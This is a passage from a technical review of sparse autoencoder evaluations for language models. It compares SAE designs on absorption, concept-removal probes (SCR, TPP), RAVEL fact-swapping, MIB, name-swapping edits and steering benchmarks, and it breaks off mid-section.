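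One of their experiments shows that absorption can fall substantially with almost no change in an SAE's position on the sparsity–reconstruction frontier. They took a fully trained SAE, identified its parent–child links once, and moved the parental parts back in a single update. The average share of absorption fell from 42.1% to 28.1%, while the variance explained changed by less than 0.0001 and L0 by less than 0.03.

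### Changing the model's answer

Less absorption should make interventions on the main latents more effective, and two studies measured how such interventions change the model's own answer. Chanin and colleagues used Gemma Scope SAEs to try to change which first letter the model gave for a word. They set the main latent for the true letter to zero and set the main latent for a random new letter to its average value on words starting with that letter. This worked better with about 16,000 latents than with 65,000, and best at an L0 of 75–150, which fits the finding that wider and sparser SAEs have more absorption. At layers 7–9, edits with the best SAEs had a substantial effect on average, but they worked completely on some words and not at all on others. Absorption would produce this pattern, though the researchers didn't test whether the failed edits were on absorbed words.

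Shen and colleagues compared adaptive graph SAEs with ordinary BatchTopK SAEs. For each of the 26 letters, they used a probe to choose the leading latent in each SAE, then ablated or added it on 416 new prompts.

| Intervention on the leading latent | BatchTopK | Adaptive graph |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation, average effect | 3.23 logits | 3.91 logits |
| Addition, average effect | 4.22 logits | 4.79 logits |

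The adaptive graph SAE had the larger effect for 21 letters under ablation and 24 under addition. Control edits using random directions of the same length, or unrelated latents from the adaptive graph SAE, changed the target letter's logit by at most 0.14 on average, so the effects don't come merely from disturbing the activation. However, the controls don't equalise the size of the edits between the two SAEs, and a latent with larger values would have a larger effect. In separate checks, neither rescaling the ordinary SAE's decoder nor training it for longer reproduced the improvement.

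The adaptive graph SAE's improvement was concentrated in the leading latent. Measured per active latent, its advantage was 21.0% with one latent, 5.1% with two and below 3% with more. One would expect this if the ordinary SAE contains the same information about the letter but spreads it over more latents. Ablating enough latents would then have nearly the same effect with either SAE.

The gain is also much smaller than one would expect from the absorption scores. If these scores measured the share of a letter's effect that the main latents miss, a drop from 51.4% to 9.2% would make the effect of ablating those latents about 1.9 times as large. The measured effect became only 1.2 times as large. The comparison is rough, because the two tests use different words, some letters have several main latents, and logits need not change in proportion to the activation. But it gives some reason to doubt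 that the difference between 0.49 and 0.05 is a tenfold improvement in causal faithfulness. The study compared Matryoshka, HSAE and Tree SAE only on absorption and other scores that don't involve intervening on the model, so it doesn't show whether their main latents also have larger effects on the model's spelling.

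## Removing a concept and reading the result with a probe

First letters are easy to verify, but researchers usually care about broader concepts, such as a person's gender or profession. *SAEBench* tests these with two scores, *spurious correlation removal* (SCR) and *targeted probe perturbation* (TPP). Both measure how ablating a concept's latents changes a probe's accuracy. Matryoshka SAEs lead on both scores. However, these are the two *SAEBench* tests that don't run the language model after the ablation, so the lead may not carry over to the model's behaviour.

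### SHIFT: removing gender from a profession classifier

Both scores come from SHIFT, a debiasing method that Marks and colleagues introduced in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They trained a linear classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses in short professional biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender alone. On a balanced set with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, it got the profession right 61.9% of the time, while its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time.

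The researchers found 67 latents that influenced the classifier and looked at the texts that activated each one. They judged 55 of them irrelevant to the task, such as latents that promote female-associated words in biographies of women. Zeroing these 55 latents raised the classifier's accuracy on profession to 88.5% and lowered its agreement with gender to 54.0%, close to chance. A classifier trained on balanced data reached 93.0% accuracy on profession. Ablating 55 neurons instead gave only 75.5%, even though the researchers used the gender labels to choose them.

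SHIFT originally needed ReLU SAEs at 16 places in the model. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) reached 90% accuracy with a single TopK SAE on the layer that the classifier reads, compared with 88% for the full set of ReLU SAEs. With ReLU SAEs on only the last two residual-stream layers, accuracy was 79%. This suggests that the TopK SAE represented gender with fewer latents, although the SAEs also differed in width and training.

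### Spurious correlation removal

SCR automates SHIFT so that no one has to judge the latents by hand. For professors and nurses, it works as follows:

1. Train a biased probe on male professors and female nurses, and a second probe on gender alone.
2. Give each latent $i$ an attribution score, $(d_i \cdot p)(\bar z_i^{+} - \bar z_i^{-})$. Here $p$ is the direction of the gender probe, and $\bar z_i^{+}$ and $\bar z_i^{-}$ are the latent's average values on texts about each gender. A latent that is equally active for men and women scores zero.
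3. Zero the latents with the largest scores, positive or negative, and leave the reconstruction error in place.
4. Measure the biased probe's accuracy on profession in the balanced set.

The score is the share of the lost accuracy that the ablation restores:

$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

$A_{\text{base}}$ and $A_{\text{abl}}$ are the biased probe's accuracies before and after the ablation, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on profession. With the accuracies from SHIFT, the score would be $(88.5 - 61.9)/(93.0 - 61.9) = 0.86$.

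*SAEBench* averages the score over four pairs of professions and four pairs of product categories from Amazon reviews, where the sentiment of the review replaces gender. It varies the number of ablated latents from 5 to 500 and reports most results for 20. The 2024 paper also tried using a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to filter the latents by their apparent meaning. The scores with and without this filter correlated at 0.81, so *SAEBench* omits it.

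The concept that the test removes depends on the language model. The biased probe relied mostly on gender in Pythia-70M but mostly on profession in Gemma-2-2B. Karvonen and colleagues therefore ablated profession latents in Gemma-2-2B and measured how well the probe then classified gender. For professors and nurses, ablating latents from the best SAE raised the accuracy on gender from 64% to 83% and lowered the accuracy on profession from 86% to 65%. The two accuracies can add up to at most 150%, because the correct answers for gender and profession are opposite for half the people in the balanced set.

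### Targeted probe perturbation

SCR needs data with two labels that can be made to coincide. TPP works with any set of classes, such as accountants, architects, attorneys, dentists and filmmakers. The experimenter trains one probe per class, picks the latents that contribute most to each probe, and zeroes one class's latents at a time. If $A_j$ is the accuracy of probe $j$ before any ablation and $A_{i,j}$ its accuracy after ablating the latents for class $i$, the score is

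$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \underset{i}{\text{mean}}\,(A_i - A_{i,i}) \;-\; \underset{i \neq j}{\text{mean}}\,(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

This is the average damage to the intended probe minus the average damage to the others. (The original papers print the differences with the opposite sign, which would make good scores negative.)

Suppose all five probes start at 95%. Zeroing the attorney latents lowers the attorney probe to 65% and the other four to 93%, so the gap is $30 - 2 = 28$ points. If every class behaves this way, the score is 0.28. Suppose instead that some of the chosen latents respond to office work in general, so the accountant probe also falls to 65%. The average drop in the other probes rises to $(30 + 2 + 2 + 2)/4 = 9$ points, and the gap for attorneys shrinks to 21 points.

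SCR mainly tests completeness, since any gender information left in other latents or in the reconstruction error can still bias the probe. TPP puts more weight on isolation, because it subtracts the drop in probe accuracy on other classes.

### Scores by design and sparsity

The 2024 paper compared ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs at layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, ablating up to 50 latents. TopK and JumpReLU clearly beat ReLU on both scores. The JumpReLU SAEs came from Gemma Scope, so they differed in training as well as design.

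*SAEBench* provides the better comparison because its SAEs were trained under matched conditions. For dictionaries of about 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B, Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs had the best SCR and TPP scores at an L0 of 40–200, and that ReLU SAEs did worse than every other design on both. They report that Matryoshka SAEs led by 30–40% on the metrics with the clearest differences, which include SCR. On the benchmark's website, they note that the other five designs are often hard to tell apart. Four designs rank above Matryoshka SAEs on reconstruction, but none matches them on SCR or TPP.

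Above an L0 of 200, Matryoshka SAEs are often no better than other designs. Their lead is clearest in the largest dictionaries and may disappear in smaller ones. On SCR, they have no lead in Pythia-160M. This may again be because the smaller model represents the tested concepts less well, but it leaves only one language model supporting the lead on SCR. The ranking is similar whether 5 or 50 latents are ablated, but it doesn't hold at 500.

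The two scores also peak at different sparsity levels. SCR is usually highest at an L0 of 20–200, whereas TPP keeps improving as L0 rises and is best above 400. Choosing an SAE by TPP would therefore give a much denser one than choosing by SCR. The researchers had not expected this difference. They suggest that very sparse SAEs must pack several concepts into each active latent, but that should lower SCR too.

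### Wider dictionaries

With a fixed number of ablated latents, most designs do worse on SCR as the dictionary grows from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, while Matryoshka SAEs generally improve. The decline could simply reflect ablating a smaller share of the dictionary, since 20 latents are 0.5% of the smallest dictionary but only 0.03% of the largest. To check this, Karvonen and colleagues compared dictionaries of 16,000 and 65,000 latents with anywhere from 5 to 500 latents ablated, and most designs still got worse with width. The JumpReLU SAEs in Gemma Scope also declined on both SCR and TPP as width increased, up to a million latents.

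The researchers suspect feature splitting or absorption, either of which would spread a concept over more latents than the experimenter ablates. But ReLU SAEs are an exception, improving on SCR between 16,000 and 65,000 latents, though from the lowest scores of any design. They also had the worst absorption, so absorption can't be the whole explanation. Wider SAEs may also need more training than narrow ones, and these were all trained on the same number of tokens.

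There is better evidence about why Matryoshka SAEs do well. Bussmann and colleagues trained variants with a weaker nested loss, either by giving the smaller portions of the dictionary less weight or by using three portions instead of five. Both variants did less damage to the language model's predictions when their reconstructions replaced the activations, but both scored lower on SCR. The activation function stayed the same, so this links the Matryoshka SAEs' lead to the nested loss. In this case, improving the frontier made the separation of concepts worse.

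### How reliable the scores are

David Chanin, a co-author of *SAEBench*, has since argued that researchers should stop using both scores (*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, 2026). He first ran each test five times on one Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed. The last column of the table shows how far apart the scores from two single runs must be for the difference to be statistically significant.

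| Score | Latents ablated | Average | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 10 | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| SCR | 500 | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| TPP | 50 | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.345 | 0.039 |

A 30–40% lead over an SCR score of 0.174 would be 0.05–0.07, so this kind of noise probably doesn't explain Matryoshka's lead on SCR. The same relative lead on TPP with 50 latents would be less than 0.04, which is too small to establish from a single pair of runs.

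Chanin also tracked the scores of two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs during training. With 500 ablated latents, SCR and TPP both fell as training went on. With ten, SCR still fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, but not for the Matryoshka SAEs. Chanin takes a falling score as a sign that the metric is faulty, since training should make an SAE better. But absorption also increases with training, so the BatchTopK SAEs may have become worse at separating concepts. This could explain why only their SCR fell with ten ablated latents. It explains the results with 500 less convincingly, because the Matryoshka SAEs' scores fell there too.

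Chanin tested SCR on artificial activations built from a known list of features, which makes the result harder to dismiss. The test compared a perfect dictionary, constructed from the true features, with 35 trained SAEs. With ten latents ablated, SCR ranked the perfect dictionary below 11 of the SAEs. The fixed number of ablated latents may explain this, because a perfect dictionary needs only one latent for the unwanted feature, and zeroing ten also removes nine other features.

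Among the trained SAEs, SCR with ten latents ablated correlated at +0.65 with how closely the decoder directions matched the true features. The correlation fell to −0.31 with 50 latents and −0.64 with 500. The usual setting of 20 falls between ten, where SCR works fairly well, and 50, where it is misleading. Even with ten, the correlation ranged from +0.90 to −0.10 across variants of the artificial data. TPP with ten latents showed no correlation. Matryoshka's lead on SCR is still believable because Matryoshka SAEs also had much lower absorption in the spelling tests, but the size of the lead is not very informative.

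### What a probe's accuracy leaves out

Even a perfectly reliable SCR score would not show that a latent affects the language model's behaviour. The SAE and the probe both work on stored activations from the same layer. If the biased probe has direction $w$ and gives an activation the score $s$, then zeroing a set of latents $L$ changes the score to

$$s' = s - \sum_{i \in L} z_i\,(d_i \cdot w)$$

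The formula contains only the latents' values, their decoder directions and the probe, so replacing all of Gemma-2-2B's layers after the SAE with random ones would not change any SCR or TPP score.

In a *SAEBench* control experiment, Karvonen and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-1B and on a copy of it with random weights. The SAEs from the random copy had higher TPP scores, although that model had never learned to predict text. The researchers warn against comparing TPP between models, because the probes on the random model started from a lower accuracy, but the result still shows that SAEs can score well on a model that has learned no behaviour.

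SHIFT itself came closer to a behavioural test. Marks and colleagues ablated latents throughout Pythia-70M, and the layers in between processed the edited activations before they reached the classifier. In the 2024 comparison, ablating latents at the input embedding alone raised the accuracy on profession to 86%, so the effect passed through several layers. But the outcome was still the classifier's accuracy, not the text Pythia would produce.

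SCR and TPP use zero ablation because, unlike steering, it fully succeeds only if the experimenter has found all of a concept's latents. This is a good reason to prefer it as a test of completeness, but it doesn't answer the objection about behaviour, because the test is no stricter about whether later layers use what the dictionary contains.

SCR measures how completely a concept has been removed only relative to one probe. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) specifies that, in its own use of the test, the biased probe is not retrained after the ablation. Gender information could therefore remain in a direction that this probe does not use but a new probe, or the language model, could. SHIFT included an optional check for this, in which Marks and colleagues retrained their classifier on the same biased data after the ablation. The classifier could have gone back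 to using gender, but its accuracy on profession rose to 93.1% and its match with gender fell to 52.0%. SCR would test completeness better if it included this step.

Matryoshka's lead therefore supports the claim that its dictionary gathers a concept such as gender into fewer latents and mixes it less with other concepts. Ablating those latents should also have cleaner effects on the model's output if later layers use roughly the same gender direction as the probe. The spelling experiments give some reason to expect that they do, since the model used the first-letter direction that a probe had found. An experimenter could test this for gender by zeroing the gender latents while Gemma processes a nurse's biography and checking whether the model still continues with "she".

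## Changing one fact about a city and leaving the others

SCR and TPP measure effects on a probe, but researchers have also tested whether latents separate related facts in the language model's own answers. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built the RAVEL dataset (Resolving Attribute-Value Entanglements in Language Models) for this purpose. For example, a language model might learn that Paris is in France and in Europe, and that people there speak French. If an SAE has separate latents for these attributes, an experimenter should be able to change the model's answer about Paris's country to Japan without changing its answer that people there speak French.

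### How the test works

The dataset covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, and experimenters mostly keep the facts that the model already gets right. The edit is a swap between two prompts, applied to many latents at once. Karvonen and colleagues run it in *SAEBench* as follows:

1. Run the model on a question about Paris and on a sentence such as "Tokyo is a city", and take the activation at the last token of each city's name.
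2. Encode both activations with the SAE, which gives the latent values $z^{\text{Paris}}$ and $z^{\text{Tokyo}}$.
3. Copy some of Tokyo's values into Paris. A *mask* $m$ with one entry per latent, each 0 or 1, determines which:

$$z_i = (1 - m_i)\,z_i^{\text{Paris}} + m_i\,z_i^{\text{Tokyo}}$$

4. Decode the result, insert it at the Paris token, and let the model continue.

The experimenters learn a separate mask for each attribute by gradient descent. During training, each $m_i$ can take any value between 0 and 1, but a temperature setting gradually forces it to either 0 or 1.

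The *cause* score is the share of questions about the target attribute that the model now answers with Tokyo's value. The *isolation* score is the share of questions about other attributes that it still answers with Paris's value. The final disentanglement score is their average.

In an invented example, swapping the country latents makes the model place Paris in Japan 70% of the time. The model still answers "French" to 95% of the language questions and "Europe" to 85% of the continent questions. Cause is 0.70, isolation is 0.90, and the final score is 0.80.

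An edit that does nothing has a cause score of 0 and an isolation score of 1, so it averages 0.5. Swapping the entire activation also averages about 0.5, because its cause score is about 1 and its isolation score is about 0. These baselines rise when the two cities share attributes. If both cities are on the same continent in 40% of the pairs, doing nothing gives the "new" continent 40% of the time, for an average of 0.7.

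A perfect score may also be impossible. Huang and colleagues found that country and language were hard to separate even with methods that learn directions specifically for each attribute, so the model itself may not represent them completely separately.

Huang and colleagues tested a ReLU SAE with 16,384 latents on Llama 2 7B. It scored 48.6% on new entities and 46.8% on new question templates, slightly below what the formula gives for doing nothing. The best method, a version of *distributed alignment search* (DAS), scored 60.1% and 65.6%. DAS learns a rotation of the activation and swaps a few of the rotated coordinates. It trains the rotation on the same kind of swap that the test uses, so researchers treat it as an estimate of what is achievable. The comparison put the SAE at a disadvantage, because Huang and colleagues chose its latents with a linear classifier, while DAS learned from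 the effects of interventions. Later studies selected SAE latents with a learned mask instead.

### Four open SAEs for GPT-2 small

In *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) compared OpenAI's TopK SAE, a ReLU SAE by Joseph Bloom, and two of the end-to-end SAEs that Braun and colleagues trained at Apollo Research. They tried to change a city's country without changing its continent, and the reverse. As a baseline, they learned the same kind of mask over the model's raw neurons.

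The table gives the results for changing the country. The scores are percentages, and the errors are average squared reconstruction errors.

| Units swapped | Layer 1: error | Layer 1: score | Layer 5: error | Layer 5: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 0 | 94 | 0 | 94 |
| Neurons | 0 | 71 | 0 | 73 |
| TopK | 152 | 73 | 644 | 70 |
| ReLU | 551 | 43 | 937 | 64 |
| End-to-end, output and later layers | 2,130 | 59 | 2,383 | 44 |
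| End-to-end, output only | 2,245 | 54 | 2,353 | 44 |

The TopK SAE had the smallest reconstruction error and the best score of the four at each layer. At layer 5, the ReLU SAE came second on both. At layer 1, its error was about a quarter of the end-to-end SAEs' errors, but it still had the lowest score. Better reconstruction went with better separation in most of these comparisons, but not all. The four SAEs also differ in training data and sparsity, so the results can't show that the TopK activation function caused the advantage.

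Part of the ReLU SAE's problem at layer 1 was damage from the reconstruction itself. When Chaudhary and Geiger inserted its reconstruction without an edit, the model answered only 56% of the country-edit prompts correctly, compared with 95% for TopK. Reconstruction damage doesn't explain all the results, though. It is hard to reconcile with those for one of the end-to-end SAEs, whose unedited reconstruction left the model with 1% of its knowledge even though edits through the same SAE produced the right country 86% of the time.

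TopK's tie with the neurons is also weak evidence for TopK, because it's possible that neither separated country from continent at all. To change the country at layer 1, the neuron mask swapped 89% of the neurons. The model then gave the new country 96% of the time but kept the old continent only 46% of the time. To change the continent, the mask swapped 12% of the neurons, which preserved the country 97% of the time and produced the new continent 48% of the time. Swapping every neuron in the first case and none in the second would give similar numbers if a little under half of the pairs shared a continent. The TopK SAE's accuracies were within five points of the neurons' in both cases. DAS got above 90% on both attributes, so the activation does contain separate directions for country and continent.

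The study used only 40 cities, because GPT-2 small has learned facts about few of them and the researchers excluded names longer than one token. They split pairs of cities at random into training and test sets, so the same cities appear in both, which should make the task easier for the SAEs.

### Scores by design and sparsity

*SAEBench* applies the test to its matched SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, using three attributes of cities and three of Nobel laureates. Karvonen and colleagues train each mask on 7,000 examples and test it on 3,000 more. Half of the training examples reward changing the target attribute, and the other half reward preserving the other attributes. DAS combined with a mask scores 0.87.

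With about 65,000 latents, the SAE designs rank much as they do on SCR and TPP. Matryoshka SAEs score best at an L0 of 40–200 but often lose their lead at higher L0, and ReLU SAEs do worse than all the newer designs. Scores generally improve with L0 and are best above 400, as with TPP.

*SAEBench* leaves out the reconstruction error in this test, although it keeps the error in SCR and TPP. Karvonen and colleagues found that adding it back often lowered the score by about 0.02, possibly because the error comes from the Paris activation and still contains some of the information the edit is meant to replace. But leaving the error out may also remove information about facts the edit should preserve, so a better reconstruction helps an SAE on this test even if its latents are no cleaner.

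Better reconstruction could explain part of the improvement at high L0. Another possible reason is that very sparse SAEs pack several concepts into one latent, as Karvonen and colleagues suspect. Matryoshka's lead is harder to explain by reconstruction, because four of the other designs reconstruct more accurately at low L0. That lead is some of the better evidence that the nested loss separates concepts in a way that affects the model's behaviour.

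The lead probably isn't due to reduced absorption alone. *C²R* (2026) adds a training penalty to BatchTopK SAEs that reduces both feature splitting and absorption, though not to Matryoshka's level. The resulting SAEs scored about the same on RAVEL as ordinary BatchTopK SAEs. So an SAE can improve clearly on the first-letter test without getting better at changing one fact about a city.

Sparsity also complicates comparisons with newer designs, so a ranking on RAVEL means little unless it specifies L0. *AdaptiveK* (2025) reports a score of 0.62 for SAEs that adjust the number of active latents to the complexity of the text, well above TopK and Matryoshka at similar L0. P-anneal and some other designs matched or exceeded that score, but only with an L0 above 1,000.

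A recent method changes how the SAE finds its active latents. An ordinary encoder scores each latent with one fixed projection of the activation. Suppose two latents have directions with a cosine similarity of 0.6, and the activation contains only the first. If the encoder uses these same directions, the second latent gets a score of 0.6 and may fire even though its feature is absent, in which case a swap would copy a false value.

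*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the encoder with repeated updates in which overlapping latents compete. Once one latent accounts for the activation, little evidence remains for another that overlaps with it. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the paper's method, BeFOND, scored higher on RAVEL than JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. It kept improving as the dictionary grew from 16,000 to 524,000 latents, while the other designs mostly levelled off. BeFOND also learns its dictionary differently, so the improvement may not come only from the competition between latents. The result still suggests that changing the activation function or nesting the loss leaves a substantial part of the problem unsolved.

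### What the learned mask adds

A good RAVEL score shows that some set of latents separates the attributes, but this set may be large and hard to interpret. Gradient descent searches for the set that scores best on the test, and neither Chaudhary and Geiger nor Karvonen and colleagues describe a limit on its size. In the GPT-2 study, the mask for changing the country with the TopK SAE at layer 1 swapped about 70% of the active latents, and the mask for changing the continent swapped about 30%. These masks divided the dictionary into two large groups rather than picking out a few latents one could label "country".

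In RAVEL, a learned mask can compensate when an SAE splits one attribute across many latents, but not when a single latent mixes two attributes. Suppose an SAE has split "country" into fifty latents, one for cities in France, one for cities in Japan, and so on. The mask can include all fifty, so the split doesn't lower the score. But if a "Tokyo" latent contributes both the country and the language, the mask can only swap that latent or leave it alone. It therefore changes both attributes or neither, which lowers the score. In SCR, where the experimenter usually ablates only 20 latents, both mixing and splitting lower the score.

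This difference may explain why *C²R* had no effect on RAVEL, if it mostly repaired splitting. It also makes Matryoshka's lead more informative, since a mask should already cancel any advantage from having fewer latents per concept. The lead presumably comes from less mixing, or from latents that work for more cities.

The mask also makes it hard to tell how much of a score is due to the SAE. A search over tens of thousands of directions might find a useful set even in a poor dictionary, which is why the tests with random dictionaries, discussed below, matter. Raw neurons provide a partial check, because the same search is run on them without any dictionary.

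### SAE latents against neurons in larger models

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) made this comparison on several tasks in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. In one set of its tests, researchers first write down a simple causal model of how a task might work. For a multiple-choice question, the causal model might first find the position of the right answer and then look up its letter. They then swap the units that supposedly carry one of these variables and check whether the language model's answer changes as the causal model predicts.

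Mueller and colleagues learned masks over neurons and over the latents of two public suites, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for Gemma-2-2B, averaged over layers.

| Variable | Neurons | SAE latents | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A city's continent | 66 | 64 | 75 |
| A city's country | 53 | 49 | 57 |
| A city's language | 54 | 53 | 62 |
| Position of the right answer | 63 | 51 | 77 |
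| Letter of the right answer | 84 | 73 | 95 |

The benchmark reports 16 such comparisons between neurons and SAE latents, across four tasks and two language models. Neurons have the higher average in all 16. If we count only the best layer, SAE latents score higher in three comparisons, each by one point.

MIB doesn't compare SAE designs, but it does test a newer one, Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs. These are well ahead of ReLU SAEs on the sparsity–reconstruction frontier, yet with a learned mask they don't separate these variables better than neurons do. The comparison favours neurons in two ways. Neurons reconstruct the activation perfectly, while any swap through an SAE has to deal with the SAE's reconstruction error. The mask also needs examples that specify the right answer after each swap, so the comparison doesn't test the appeal of SAEs, which is that researchers can find and label latents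 without knowing in advance which variable they want.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that a public competition on the same benchmark produced large improvements, which came from methods that used non-linear functions or small neural networks during training. This suggests that some of these variables don't correspond to simple directions in the activation. If so, an SAE with a linear decoder could not isolate them, however well it reconstructs the activation.

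### Swapping names with two latents

The newer designs have a much clearer advantage in a second editing test. It uses *indirect object identification*, a task in which the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier research identified the attention heads that GPT-2 small uses for this task. Three attributes determine the answer: the repeated name, the other name, and which of them comes first.

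Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, built a reference dictionary from these attributes. The direction for "the other name is Mary" is the average activation over prompts where this is true, minus the average over all prompts. To replace Mary with Mike, they subtract one direction and add another:

$$x' = x - u_{\text{Mary}} + u_{\text{Mike}}$$

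With an SAE, they look for which latents to remove and add to bring the activation as close as possible to its value on the prompt about Mike. They then count how often the model predicts the same next word with the edited activation as with the real activation from that prompt.

An SAE could pass this test with a latent for each whole sentence, so the researchers also measure how much of the activation an edit replaces. The weight of latent $i$ is

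$$w_i = \frac{z_i\, d_i \cdot (\hat{x} - b_D)}{\|\hat{x} - b_D\|_2^2}$$

and the weights of all active latents add up to 1. A precise edit removes about as much weight as the reference edit does.

The 2024 version tested only basic ReLU SAEs, which controlled the model less well than the reference dictionary. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), the conference version, added gated and TopK SAEs. In its main comparison, each edit could remove one latent and add one, as in the reference method. ReLU SAEs were again markedly worse than the reference dictionary, while gated and especially TopK SAEs came close to it. SAEs with random decoder directions did much worse than trained ones.

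Agreement was best when the researchers could choose different latents for each prompt. The edits worked less well when the researchers had to choose latents by how well each latent's activity matched the name or position. The newer designs therefore contain useful directions for this task, but an experimenter who relies on labels may not find the best ones.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task*, also checked which training metrics predict good edits. For each attention head, they compared 56 versions of an SAE, taken from 14 points in training at each of four penalty strengths. Versions with lower L0 tended to produce edits that came closer to the target activation. By this geometric measure, L0 was a better predictor of edit quality than the other quantity on a frontier plot, how much of the model's performance the reconstruction preserved.

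This seems to contradict RAVEL, where a higher L0 helps, but the two tests allow very different edits. If only two latents can change, each must carry a whole attribute, which is more likely in an SAE with few active latents. A mask of unlimited size can cover an attribute spread across many latents, so sparsity matters less.

The setting was also unusually favourable to TopK. The researchers trained the SAEs in the comparison only on sentences of this type, and set $k$ to 3, the number of attributes they already knew to be relevant. ReLU SAEs trained on ordinary web text did worse than those trained on the task, and the researchers often had to change 32 or more latents to get a noticeable effect. The comparison didn't include gated or TopK SAEs trained on ordinary text, which are the kind researchers use in practice.

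## Steering with features from ninety autoencoders

The name-swapping test covers a single sentence pattern. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared SAE designs on open-ended text in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* They trained 90 SAEs, amplified single latents while a language model answered ordinary instructions, and had another language model rate the answers. They mainly wanted to know whether SAEs with more interpretable latents also steer better. They did not test whether SAEs with a better sparsity–reconstruction frontier steer better, and they left out Matryoshka SAEs, but their results allow a rough comparison of the other designs.

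### How the steering score works

The score comes from a benchmark for steering methods that Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, introduced. The experimenter starts with a latent and a short description of its concept, gives the model an instruction that has nothing to do with the concept, and steers with the latent while the model answers. The steering strength is relative to the latent's own scale, for example its largest value on ordinary text. A second language model then gives the answer 0, 1 or 2 points for containing the concept ($C$), for following the instruction ($I$) and for fluency ($F$). The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

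$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

If any rating is 0, the score is 0.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) includes examples of rated answers, each scored by the harmonic mean of its ratings for concept, instruction and fluency. A model steered with an "alcohol" latent was asked how to wish someone good evening in French. It answered correctly, then warned against excessive drinking. It got 2 points for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so its score is $3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5$. A model steered with a "China" latent was asked to suggest places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, but described Beijing. It got 2 points for the concept, 0 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so its score is 0, although the ordinary average would be 1.

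The harmonic mean is therefore high only if control succeeds and the answer stays usable, so it also crudely tests isolation. This also explains why average scores are so low. With whole-number ratings, the lowest score above 0 is 1, so an average of 0.133 means at least 87% of answers scored 0.

### Interpretability and steering

Wang and colleagues trained 30 SAEs on a middle layer of each of three models: Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B. Each set of 30 combines five designs (BatchTopK, gated, JumpReLU, ReLU and TopK) with six target values of L0, from about 50 to about 820. Every SAE has 16,384 latents and was trained on about 500 million tokens from the same text collection.

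For each SAE, the researchers drew 100 latents at random from 1,000 that a language model had described. The interpretability score measures how well a description predicts which of 14 new text snippets activate its latent. The steering test uses the same description as the concept. Each latent gets ten instructions, five for choosing the best of six steering strengths and five for the final score.

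The researchers compared the two scores using *Kendall's rank correlation*, which is the number of SAE pairs that both scores put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Suppose that four SAEs rank A, B, C, D on interpretability and A, C, B, D on steering. Only B and C are reversed, so the other five of the six pairs agree and the correlation is $(5 - 1)/6 \approx 0.67$. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

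Across all 90 SAEs, the correlation was 0.298, so the two scores agree on about 65% of pairs. The table shows the correlation within each design and at each sparsity level.

| SAEs compared | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.32 | 0.00 to 0.64 |
| Gated | −0.20 | −0.55 to 0.19 |
| JumpReLU | 0.42 | 0.06 to 0.72 |
| ReLU | 0.36 | 0.03 to 0.65 |
| TopK | 0.39 | 0.03 to 0.70 |
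| L0 near 50 | 0.54 | 0.16 to 0.87 |
| L0 near 80 | 0.35 | 0.00 to 0.63 |
| L0 near 160 | 0.18 | −0.25 to 0.55 |
| L0 near 320 | 0.18 | −0.16 to 0.52 |
| L0 near 520 | −0.22 | −0.59 to 0.16 |
| L0 near 820 | −0.05 | −0.44 to 0.38 |

The correlation is clearest in the sparsest SAEs and seems to disappear in the densest. The intervals are wide because each design has only 18 SAEs and each sparsity level only 15, so the negative value for gated SAEs may be due to chance. Every row also mixes three language models, so a model whose SAEs score high on both measures would raise the correlation even if the measures were unrelated among SAEs trained on the same model.

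Some of the positive correlation may come from how the test works. A description that fits its latent badly predicts activations badly and also makes the judge in the steering test look for the wrong concept, so it can lower both scores even when the latent itself is fine.

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues correlated steering with two measures of reconstruction. The correlations were −0.24 for a loss-recovered score and −0.20 for variance explained, so SAEs that reconstruct better tend to steer slightly worse. But these figures pool all six sparsity levels. Denser SAEs tend to reconstruct better, so the negative correlations may only mean that denser SAEs steer worse. The paper doesn't report the correlation at equal L0.

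### Selecting latents by their effect on the output

Many latents with good descriptions hardly steer at all. In one BatchTopK SAE, a latent for the symbol "pi" in mathematical expressions had a perfect interpretability score and a steering score of 0. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) offers an explanation for such cases by distinguishing latents that detect something in the input from latents that promote certain words in the output.

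To find the second kind, they calculate an *output score*:

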